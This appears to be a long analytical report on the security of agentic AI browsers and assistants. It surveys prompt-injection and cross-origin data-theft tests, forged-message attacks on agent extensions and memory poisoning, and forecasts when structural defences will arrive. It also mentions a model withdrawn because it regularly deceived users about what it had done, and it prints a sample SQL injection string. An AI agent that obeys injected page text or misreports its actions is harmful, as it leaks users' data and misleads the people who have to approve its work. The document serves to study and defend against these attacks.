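In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers on a Mac. They built web pages about a fictional person named Alice and the animals she likes, then asked each agent questions about the pages. The answers showed whether an agent had read an embedded frame, another tab or an earlier chat. They also tested whether each agent would type into a page and whether it would obey instructions written there.

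These tests showed what an agent did, but often not why. An agent might ignore a frame because the browser withholds the contents, or because its training makes it decline to read them. Only withholding the contents would protect the user from an attacker who finds wording that gets around the training.

OpenAI has since released Dots, assistants that keep working when the user is away. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, access to the apps the user connects, and a separate check before a dot acts. That check comes at the same point as Chrome's critic. Users can also write rules about what a dot may do.

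The table combines these findings with the companies' own descriptions. The entries for Atlas, Edge and Comet are partly guesswork, because the tests could not always separate structural limits from trained ones.

| Product and date | Structural parts | Model-level parts | User confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse, 2026 | Origin limits; a critic that sees no page text; checks on addresses | Trained planner; critic's verdicts; injection classifier | Sensitive sites, saved passwords, payments, messages |
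| OpenAI Atlas in Agent Mode, early 2026 | No access to other tabs | Obeyed instructions on a test page | User must switch on the use of logins |
| OpenAI Dots, late 2026 | Separate computer; only connected apps | Check before acting, if a model does it | Approval of some actions |
| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, early 2026 | Blocks sensitive sites such as banks | Refused instructions on a test page | Permission to read several tabs |
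| Microsoft Edge with Copilot, early 2026 | No access to frames; no actions on pages | None identified | None for reading other tabs |
| Perplexity Comet, early 2026 | No access to tabs from other origins | Refused instructions on a test page; would not type passwords | None identified |

The most restricted agents could do the least. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox sent the model the main page's text without any frames, and the user could see exactly what had been sent. An attacker would gain little from fooling such an agent, but the agent could not do tasks such as buying a T-shirt.

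Copilot in Edge appeared unaware that a page contained any frames, and told the researchers that it could not control a website. But it was the only agent that read several tabs from different origins at once without the user's permission. Chrome, Claude and the Brave browser's agent had to get permission first.

Claude for Chrome, an extension with access to every site, had the most power over web pages. The other companies built their agents into the browser. When the researchers asked, Claude for Chrome ran its own JavaScript on a page and inside a frame from another origin. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it also read passwords that the page showed only as dots. Anthropic warned users that the extension's broadest setting could put their data at risk.

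### Carrying data across origins

Four of the agents (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude and Comet) read frames from other origins. They could also type into pages, which gives an attacker a way to get the data out. Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise a page that shows her account details beside an advert. The advert contains instructions to enter the summary in a form that sends it to the attacker. The same-origin policy prevents the advert's code from reading the page, but the agent can read both and copy the account details into the form.

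Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this attack work on Atlas in both directions. They used a frame to steal data from the page around it, and a page to steal data from a frame inside it. The second version is harder to use against a real bank, because many sites block other sites from framing them or don't show private data when framed.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because they had no complete prompt injection attack. The objection was reasonable, since in the basic test of whether an agent would obey a page, the user told the agent to follow the page's instructions. Claude, Comet and Chrome refused even then, citing rules against following instructions in web content. But the researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated injection. Their result is strong evidence of what the agents could reach, but weak evidence of how easily an attacker could direct them. Where an agent has that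 much access, only the model's resistance to injection stops one site from getting another site's data.

Chrome's place among the four is surprising because Google had designed the agent not to see frames from unrelated origins. The simpler first version, which had no list of origins the agent could read, may explain this. Chromium's settings file fits this explanation, since the option to hide frames from other sites in an agent's screenshots is part of a feature that is off by default.

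The agents' memories also let information pass between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly named seven animals that Alice likes by drawing on earlier chats and pages. If a malicious page had added monkeys to the list, Comet might have repeated that too. A fake bank website could plant a false telephone number in the same way. This attack needs no injected instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions wouldn't prevent it.

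Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully to the findings, but Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper was published in April. In the paper, the researchers recommended avoiding agentic browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advised caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, and noted that Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but more limited agents. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

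### Applying the same-origin policy to agents

The security company Trail of Bits had carried out similar attacks with working injections. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) described tests of several agentic browsers, which the company did not name because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure. The testers made agents repeat false information, log the user into an account the attacker controlled, and fetch private data from sites where the user was logged in. In one test they sent a message to an Instagram user, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked the names of contacts or parts of other messages.

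The testers found that the models' training did little to stop attacks. They also noted that many agentic browsers ran versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security updates, so an attacker could combine an injection with a browser bug that Google had already fixed.

As a quick mitigation, Trail of Bits recommended running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This would prevent most of the thefts but also remove much of the convenience people want from an agent.

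Its longer-term proposal is a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation:

- If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If the list has one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If the list has several origins, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

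An ordinary program could apply these rules exactly, without judging what is relevant. But they would rule out Parker's shopping example, because once the agent had read the recipe site and the shop, it could no longer send the shop an order. Chrome's design allows the order, but text on the recipe site may then affect what goes in the basket. No company has yet found a rule as simple as the same-origin policy that still lets an agent combine information from several sites. Researchers are working on it, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* in June.

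### Forged messages between page and agent

An attacker may not need to manipulate the model. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum et al., 2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome, including Sider, which had six million users.

Most of these products had the same basic design. A background process received the user's instructions and communicated with the language model. A small script in each web page's renderer process reported what was on the page and carried out actions there. The two exchanged messages through the browser. This separated web pages from the process that controlled the agent, much as Chrome separates them from its browser process.

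The researchers assumed that an attacker had already used an ordinary bug to take over the renderer process of his own page. He could then send the background process a message that looked like an instruction from the user. None of the nine products properly checked whether such a message had come from the panel where the user types, so the agent would carry out the attacker's instruction on other sites. In demonstrations, the researchers retrieved a victim's unpublished paper from a conference website and sent phishing emails in the victim's name. In a second attack, the renderer requested the agent's stored data, which could include past conversations and the secret keys for a paid language model.

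These attacks take more skill than writing a product review, because the attacker first needs a bug that lets them run code in a renderer. Lee and colleagues counted an average of at least one such bug in Chrome every two months from 2023 to 2025. Site Isolation normally confines the attacker to one site, but a badly built agent could give them access to all the others.

Google had dealt with a similar flaw in Chrome, whose browser process once returned cookies for any origin that a renderer named. Lee and colleagues recommend similar remedies, which are to check where each instruction came from and to restrict stored data according to the process that requests it. Developers can write such checks in ordinary code, so this part of the problem should be much easier to fix than prompt injection. The study did not cover Atlas, Comet or Chrome's own agent, which have closed code that is harder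 to analyse.

Those products also have connections that attackers can exploit. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The user has to install the extension first. Websites can also offer tools directly to an agent through WebMCP. Montti (2026) reported in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Google warns in its WebMCP guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through these tools.

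### Agents that use people's own accounts

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 for some paying customers. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for companies using ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot might notice that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it must read receipts, emails and the shop's website, any of which might contain text from a stranger.

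Each dot works on its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This resembles the separate browser that Trail of Bits recommended. A dot doesn't automatically get every login in its user's browser, so an attacker who takes control of it can't reach an account that the user never connected. But people need to connect their email, calendars and work files to a dot for it to be useful, and the separate computer does little to keep those connected accounts apart from one another.

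Someone using auto browse can watch a log of each step in the tab and take over at any time. A dot often works when nobody is watching, so a user deciding whether to approve its request has to rely more on what it reports. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it had abandoned another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, adds that Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

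Meta's free agent, Muse, has reached a larger audience. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number who regularly let Muse act for them may be much smaller. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

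Zuckerberg has said Meta will pay for Muse by taking a share of the transactions it makes. Meta will therefore earn more when users complete more purchases, and every request for approval gives people a chance to change their minds. Meta also has a reason to prevent fraud, since people who lose money through Muse may stop using it.

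## What sets the pace of a structural fix, and how agents differ from browsers

Other structural fixes have taken very different amounts of time. Linux developers took less than eight months to adopt a published design for hiding the operating system's memory from ordinary programs. Developers have had a complete fix for SQL injection since at least 2004, but in 2025 the flaw still ranked second on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Google planned for more than four years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, then kept them. These cases suggest that agents will be harder to fix than browsers in most respects, although agent makers have fewer old features to preserve.

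### Kernel page-table isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to the machine. The processor uses a page table to determine which memory a program can reach. On ordinary PC processors, Linux used to include the kernel's memory in each program's page table and mark it as off limits. This made switching between the program and the kernel fast, but hardware flaws let attackers find out where the kernel's code and data were in memory.

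On 4 May 2017, a team at Graz University of Technology posted a fix called KAISER to a Linux mailing list (Gruss, *x86_64*, 2017). KAISER gives each program two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses one that leaves out nearly all of the kernel. When the program needs the kernel, a small piece of code that appears in both tables switches to the full one, then switches back. The patch added 176 lines in 20 files.

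Kernel developers introduced a new version of kernel page-table isolation at the end of October 2017. By 20 December they had reached version 163, which contained 51 patches. Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that people would ordinarily debate such a fundamental change for years, especially one that slowed computers by an estimated 5%. He thought it looked like a security fix that developers were preparing for a deadline.

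The deadline was the disclosure of Meltdown on 3 January 2018. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, had merged the change by 30 December, as Corbet (2017) reported in *Kernel page-table isolation merged*. The change reached users in Linux 4.15 in late January. *security things in Linux v4.15* (kees, 2018) calls it "a giant amount of work", which many people shared over several months.

Several things made this possible. Processors could already switch between page tables, so nobody had to invent a new kind of barrier. One project controlled the code and could keep existing programs working, including older ones that relied on a rarely used processor feature. Anyone who found the slowdown unacceptable could turn the protection off. The developers also had a head start because, before the public knew about Meltdown, the Graz team had designed KAISER to hide the kernel's location. Google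 had similarly begun Site Isolation to deal with ordinary browser bugs.

### Parameterised database queries

Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by inserting the name she types into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = 'Alice'`

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everyone's orders. With a parameterised query, the developer writes `name = ?` and the program sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats whatever arrives as a name, even text that looks like part of a command.

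An early description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998). MySQL, a widely used database, introduced the fix in 2004. Twenty years later, the US agencies CISA and the FBI were still urging software companies to use it. They published *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) after attackers used SQL injection in one file-transfer product to harm thousands of organisations. According to the alert, others had called this kind of flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

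In December 2025, David C wrote that SQL injection had peaked around 2010 and was now rare in websites, because a decade of breaches had led to better default settings. That same month, SQL injection rose from third to second place in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Both can be true, because the ranking compares types of weakness across all software and doesn't measure how many websites have them.

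Parameterised queries completely separate commands from data and place almost no burden on users. Adoption was slow because each developer had to apply the fix to each query, and one missed query could expose a whole database. CISA and the FBI recommend that companies build the safe method into the software libraries their developers use and check for it whenever developers submit code. That moves the decision from thousands of developers to a few people in charge of shared tools.

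### Third-party cookies in Chrome

A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one in the address bar. If an advertising company has adverts on a news site and a shop, its cookie lets it recognise the same browser on both and build a record of what the person does.

On 14 January 2020, Google announced that it intended to stop supporting third-party cookies in Chrome within two years, but said "we cannot get there alone". It first wanted to replace them with new tools, called Privacy Sandbox, that would still let advertisers choose and measure adverts. Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) argued that blocking the cookies without replacements would hurt websites that depend on advertising and encourage more secretive ways to track people.

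Two months later, Apple took the simpler route and blocked all third-party cookies in Safari by default. This was a smaller change than it seemed, because Safari had been restricting tracking since 2017 and already blocked most of these cookies, according to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*. Firefox also started blocking them years before Google dropped its plan, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2024).

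Google postponed its deadline several times. In July 2024 it proposed letting users choose instead, and said the transition would require a lot of work from many participants (Google, *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web*). Regulators and advertisers had opposed the original plan, according to *Google’s cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite* (Meyer, 2024). In April 2025 Google also dropped the new prompt that would have asked users to choose. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry. That October Google retired most of the replacement tools because few companies had adopted them, according to *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025).

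Engineering can't have been the main obstacle to blocking third-party cookies in Chrome, since Incognito mode already blocked them by default. Google had made the change depend on the agreement of companies that would lose money from it, and its own advertising business gave regulators a reason to examine the plan closely.

Third-party cookies are more a tracking problem than a theft problem, so they compare only loosely with Spectre or prompt injection. But someone who studied only fixes that shipped would wrongly conclude that every structural fix ships eventually.

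### What separates fast fixes from slow ones

| Case | Boundary to build on | Who had to change | Cost to users | Forcing event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel page-table isolation | The processor's page tables | One project | About 5% slower | Meltdown | Merged within eight months of the published design |
| Chrome's Site Isolation on desktop | Operating-system processes | One company and a few websites | About a tenth more memory | Spectre, near the end of the work | Five years of development |
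| Parameterised queries | The database's separation of commands and values | Every developer who writes queries | Almost none | No single event, but many breaches | Incomplete more than 20 years after MySQL added them |
| Third-party cookies in Chrome | Blocking that other browsers already used | Advertisers, publishers and Google, under regulators' scrutiny | Mostly borne by advertisers and publishers | None | Abandoned |

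The number of parties that have to act seems to matter most. Parameterised queries separated code from data very well and took little work to use, but too many people had to adopt them. Cookie blocking was technically ready, but the plan needed cooperation from businesses that had reasons to resist. In the two faster cases, one organisation could make most of the change itself.

A forcing event can bring a release forward, but it can't replace the earlier work. Spectre sped up Chrome's release of Site Isolation because the feature was nearly finished, whereas Safari still lacked it by default eight years later. Apple could use the same operating-system processes as Google and had no need to persuade advertisers, so the four factors don't fully explain Safari's delay. A company's priorities and the state of its code matter too. With so few cases, the factors are more useful for comparing agents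 with browsers than for predicting when a fix will arrive.

### Agents have no process boundary to borrow

Agents are weakest at the boundary between instructions and data. David C argues that developers who treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection will expect a fix that doesn't exist, because parameterised queries rely on databases separating the two, which language models don't do.

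David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects language models to remain confusable, so he advises limiting the damage. He likes the simplicity of reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

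This is a good argument against waiting for a fix inside the model, but it doesn't rule out a structural defence around it. Browser makers responded to Spectre by putting secrets in a different process, rather than by fixing the flaw inside the shared one. They could do this because operating systems had provided separate processes for decades. Agent makers need a similar boundary outside the model.

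*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is difficult. Traditional security depends on a small set of components that behave predictably. For example, a processor can block anything in memory marked as data from running. If a language model instead decides what to allow and is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

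The rules for an agent also change with each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent's permissions should change, but by now its context may contain a stranger's text that could influence the new permissions. Clearing the context would be safe but would lose useful information. A browser avoids this problem because the same-origin policy applies the same rule to every page, whatever the user is trying to do.

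Even when the right rule is known, it can be hard to find a place to enforce it. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at the same point on the screen might open a photograph or confirm a payment. ceLLMate, a research system, instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, which show more clearly what an action will do. CaMeL has the model write a program whose steps ordinary code can check. Agent makers can also enforce boundaries with separate computers, user accounts and web origins, but none of these separates the user's instructions from a stranger's text once both are in the same prompt.

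### Restrictions interfere with the agent's job

Site Isolation could keep a bank's data away from an advert because hardly anyone wants the advert to have it, but people use agents to move information between sites. In his post on text/plain, Lawrence gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table, order flowers and email his wife a calendar reminder. An agent confined to a computer without the user's data or logins would be much safer, but it couldn't do most of those tasks.

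Agents often need outside instructions too. An agent has to read a tool's description to learn how to use it, and the description is meant to affect what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page loading scripts from other sites. Browsers can contain those scripts because each one comes from a known address and the page's owner chose to include it. But an agent may find its next instruction halfway through a task, in a place that neither the user nor the agent's maker anticipated.

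Restrictions on agents therefore burden users much more than Site Isolation did. Agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, for example, although newer designs may narrow the gap.

Competition makes the drawbacks of a structural fix harder to accept. Lawrence thinks AI companies are rushing to give agents more power because each fears that a less cautious rival will win the market. Chrome could isolate sites before its competitors did without most users noticing. If one company's agent refused to book a restaurant and another's booked it, users would notice immediately, but they might never learn which agent had protected them from an attack.

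### How many companies have to cooperate

A few companies make the leading agents, just as a few make the main browsers. Each agent company can decide on its own to limit which sites its agent can use or to require approval for payments. On this factor, agents could do about as well as browsers.

Other defences depend on many more people. Agents connect to tools through standards such as the Model Context Protocol, and users can install packaged instructions, such as Anthropic's Claude Skills or the add-ons on OpenClaw's ClawHub. Tracking where data came from requires accurate labels for each tool's output, and limiting what a tool can do requires someone to describe its effects. ceLLMate relies on information from website developers. If each tool maker or website developer has to do this work separately, adoption could be as uneven as it was for parameterised queries.

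Agent makers could avoid some of that delay by putting labels and permissions into the software that connects tools to agents, as CISA and the FBI recommend for database queries. They could also refuse to connect tools that don't supply the information, but a company that refuses risks offering fewer tools than its rivals.

Outside companies may also have their own reasons to influence agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had been using the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures. A list of reputable companies would not have prevented this, because the prompts came from a major cloud provider.

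### Real attacks without a common deadline

Attackers have started to target agents. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). Later that month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had exploited the same underlying flaw to attack agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools to attack agents.

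This gives agent makers a reason to act that browser makers lacked with Spectre, since nobody has reported criminals using Spectre against browsers. Yet the response to Spectre was faster, because researchers had demonstrated one serious flaw, companies knew roughly when it would become public, and all of them had to respond at once. Agent makers face growing pressure but no shared deadline, because prompt injection has become public through a long series of demonstrations, and a company can answer each one with a better filter or more training.

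A costly attack on many users could push companies towards structural defences, and so could a regulator or disappointing results from training. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. SQL injection is a less encouraging precedent, because breaches continued for about a decade before better defaults became common.

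### Less old content to preserve

Agent makers have one clear advantage over browser makers. Much of the work on Site Isolation went into keeping old features and websites working. Agents have been mass-market products for only a short time, so their makers have much less to preserve.

A company can also update an agent for every user at once when the model and the software that controls it run on the company's own servers. Limited memory on cheap phones, which delayed Site Isolation on Android, matters much less for such an agent, though it still matters for agents that run inside a browser. Companies that build their own agents may also be slow to adopt a new version.

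This advantage will shrink as people build more tools and automated office routines on the current designs, because later restrictions could break them. David C sees the same danger in the history of SQL injection. By the time those attacks peaked, databases had become a core part of many websites, and few had protected themselves against the attacks. He warns that developers are now adding language models to most applications in the same way. Agent makers could probably introduce strict limits more easily now than in five years.

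### How much AI-written code could help

Google spent five years on Site Isolation, at a time when people wrote nearly all the code. AI tools now write much of it, so a comparable project might take less time. But two studies suggest the time saved could be much smaller than the increase in code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that didn't limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. The developers reached it only in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI increased output by 46%.

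The effect was larger in newer code. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This suggests AI would help agent makers more than it would have helped Mozilla with Firefox. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason.

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a broader study, by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Tools that complete lines of code increased coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The researchers didn't estimate how agents working alone affected releases, so it's probably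 fairer to compare the 30% with 140%. They attribute the gap to work that people still did, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

If coding speed were all that mattered, a 180% increase would shorten a five-year project to about 21 months. If the project sped up only as much as releases did, it would take almost four years. With the 12% increase for older code, it would take about four and a half years. These comparisons are rough because releasing many small programs is different from rebuilding one large one.

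Review is particularly important for security code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring about ordinary faults but less so about security, because a program can run normally without an important check, as V8's engineers found with their Spectre protections.

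Review has also declined at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally fell as signs of AI automation increased. After adjusting for who contributed the changes, the paper found no remaining difference in review between AI-assisted changes and others, so how some people use AI may matter more than AI itself.

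These figures may soon be out of date. The data in He et al. end in April 2026, and Demirer et al. expect better AI to help with the later stages too. AI may be well suited to a rebuild like Site Isolation, because much of the work is making existing tests pass again, which a computer can check.

Writing code accounted for little of the longest delays. Browser makers knew about the leaks through visited links and the shared cache for many years before most of them started on a fix, and third-party cookies survived in Chrome although the code to block them already existed. For agents, someone still has to find rules that stop an attacker without stopping the user's task, and then persuade tool makers and customers to accept them. AI can help researchers test such rules faster, but companies will still have to decide how much convenience to give up while their competitors give up none.

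## When structural defences for agents might arrive

Chrome's agent already has at least one limit on data flow that ordinary code enforces by default. It is slightly more likely than not that most leading agent products will have one by the end of 2028, but comparable limits on email, files and third-party tools will probably take until the early 2030s. Applying the browser lags directly to agents gives dates from December 2026 to at least December 2033, depending on the browser and the starting date used. The 2028 and early-2030s estimates adjust those dates and are rough judgements from a handful of cases.

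### Four milestones

A code-level limit on data flow is a rule, enforced by an ordinary program, about where an agent may send what it has read. A model may help set the limit, as when Chrome uses one to decide which origins are relevant, but the agent must not be able to break it. The leading products here are Chrome's auto browse, OpenAI's agents, Claude for Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse.

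| Milestone | What has to happen | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One product | A leading product enforces a code-level limit on data flow by default | Met in January 2026, narrowly |
| Most products | At least four of the six do | Apparently not met |
| Connected accounts | In most of them, the default limits also cover email, files and third-party tools | Not met |
| Independent tests | Outside teams that know a leading product's design attack it for a year and find no way to steal data across its stated limits | Not met |

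The strongest evidence that Chrome meets the one-product milestone is its rule that the agent's model can write only known, public web addresses. Chrome's origin limits are weaker evidence because a model determines which origins are relevant, and because outside researchers found the agent reading frames from unrelated sites. No leading product would qualify under a standard as strict as the same-origin policy.

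OpenAI may be the second company to ship a structural defence. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a check meant to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url qualifies if ordinary code does the detecting. Anthropic blocks its agent from banking sites, and Perplexity seems to keep Comet out of tabs from other origins, but these measures restrict what an agent can read more than where it can send data. For four of the six products, there is no good evidence of limits on both.

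The strictest limits available are optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data out of OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services, so it protects people partly by disabling the agent. OpenAI describes it as "not necessary for most users".

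Google at least has a design for connected accounts. Parker writes that Chrome sorts an agent's tool calls into reads and writes, and checks that they suit the task. A model still seems to make the decision, though. Someone who connects both her email and her work files to one of OpenAI's Dots also needs a rule about what may pass between them. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything.

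The independent-tests milestone needs two conditions to be fair. A bug that the maker can patch without changing the design shouldn't count as a failure, or Chrome's Site Isolation would have failed in 2019. The stated limits must also cover data moving between a user's sites, or a company could pass by promising very little. For a proper test, Narisetty and colleagues propose that attackers know the security policy, forge the apparent source of data, try to talk users into approving harmful actions and look for side channels. Testers would also record how many tasks the agent still completed and how often it asked for approval. The researchers' own experiment tried one kind of attack on one research system, and no published test of a leading product seems to go as far as they propose.

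Recent results for simplified defences are discouraging. In October 2026, *INFUSE* tested defences based on CaMeL and Progent with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither clearly reduced the share of successful attacks, while a model-level defence did. The CaMeL version kept only a gate on commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or second model, and the researchers say their conclusion applies only to their own adaptations. Still, a company in a hurry might well build a similarly simplified version and lose most of the protection.

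### What the browser lags give

| Browser precedent | Lag | Starting event for agents | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox on desktop, from Spectre's disclosure | 46 months | Indirect prompt injection demonstrated, February 2023 | December 2026 |
| Firefox on Android, from Spectre's disclosure | 96 months | Same | February 2031 |
| Chrome on desktop, from the start of engineering | 5 years | CaMeL published, March 2025 | March 2030 |
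| Firefox on desktop, from Chrome's release | 40 months | Auto browse released, January 2026 | May 2029 |
| Safari, from Chrome's release | At least 95 months | Same | December 2033 or later |

The dates differ because the lags start from different events. A lag measured from disclosure includes the time companies spend deciding what to do, which a lag measured from the start of engineering excludes. A lag measured from a competitor's release is the time a company takes to follow that example.

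The simplest estimate adds Firefox's lag after Spectre to February 2023, which gives December 2026. That was always too early for most products. When Spectre became public, Google had nearly finished a design that Mozilla could study from that summer. Agent makers had nothing comparable in February 2023, and CaMeL came two years later. December 2026 has now arrived and most products apparently still lack a structural limit, so the estimate was wrong.

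The March 2030 date assumes that CaMeL gave companies a design they could build on. That assumption is generous, because a workable design must handle ordinary tasks and CaMeL completed none of them on AgentDyn. If the first workable design is a newer one, such as PACE or ROPE, the five years start with its publication in 2026 and end in 2031. But if AI-written code speeds up the work by 30%, as it did for software releases, the date moves from March 2030 to January 2029.

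Chrome's engineering time is the natural guide to when a first product will ship a complete structural defence. Google met the one-product milestone only ten months after CaMeL appeared because it chose a much less ambitious defence. For most products, the 40 months Mozilla took to follow Chrome is a better guide, since other companies can now study a released agent with limits.

The 96 months Firefox took on Android are the best comparison for defences that cover connected accounts. Mozilla had a working defence on desktop and had to make it work in harder conditions, and agent makers will face a similar job when they move from websites to email and tools. No browser delay corresponds directly to the wait for independent tests. The nearest comparison is Spook.js, which researchers published 38 months after Chrome released its defence. It stole data only within a site, so the limit Google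 had stated held.

Some of the other cases are much slower. All three main browsers now split the shared cache, but that took 20 years from disclosure, and the same delay would mean 2043 for agents. Google never removed third-party cookies from Chrome.

### Adjusted estimates

For most products, May 2029 is probably a slightly late estimate. Agent makers have few old features to preserve and can update all users at once through their servers, and OpenAI may already have a partial limit in place. But agent makers have no common deadline, and users notice when a restricted agent fails to finish a task. An estimate about half a year earlier seems reasonable.

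For connected accounts, the adjustments to the February 2031 date roughly cancel out. Agents that run on a company's servers don't have to wait for cheap phones to gain memory, but many tool makers may have to supply accurate labels. The products also keep changing while researchers work on defences. In October 2026, researchers were still studying how to protect systems in which several agents work together (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

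Each range in the table leaves about a one-in-four chance that the milestone comes earlier and a one-in-four chance that it comes later or never.

| Milestone | Range | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most products | Late 2027 to mid-2030 | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Connected accounts | 2029 to 2035 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Independent tests | 2030 to after 2040 | 10% | 25% | 45% |

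These dates are imprecise. Three of the precedents are browsers responding to the same flaw, so they are weaker evidence than three separate cases would be. Someone who gave more weight to cookies or SQL injection could reasonably choose dates several years later.

The estimate for most products also depends on what counts as a limit. If a check on web addresses is enough, four companies could have one within a year. If the limit must also stop an agent from copying data from one open page into another, 2030 is more plausible than 2028.

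### The case for better training

Some people expect training to make structural defences less important. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a language model to attack the Atlas browser agent. The attacking model tries an injection in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before settling on it. Because OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, it hopes to find new attacks before they do.

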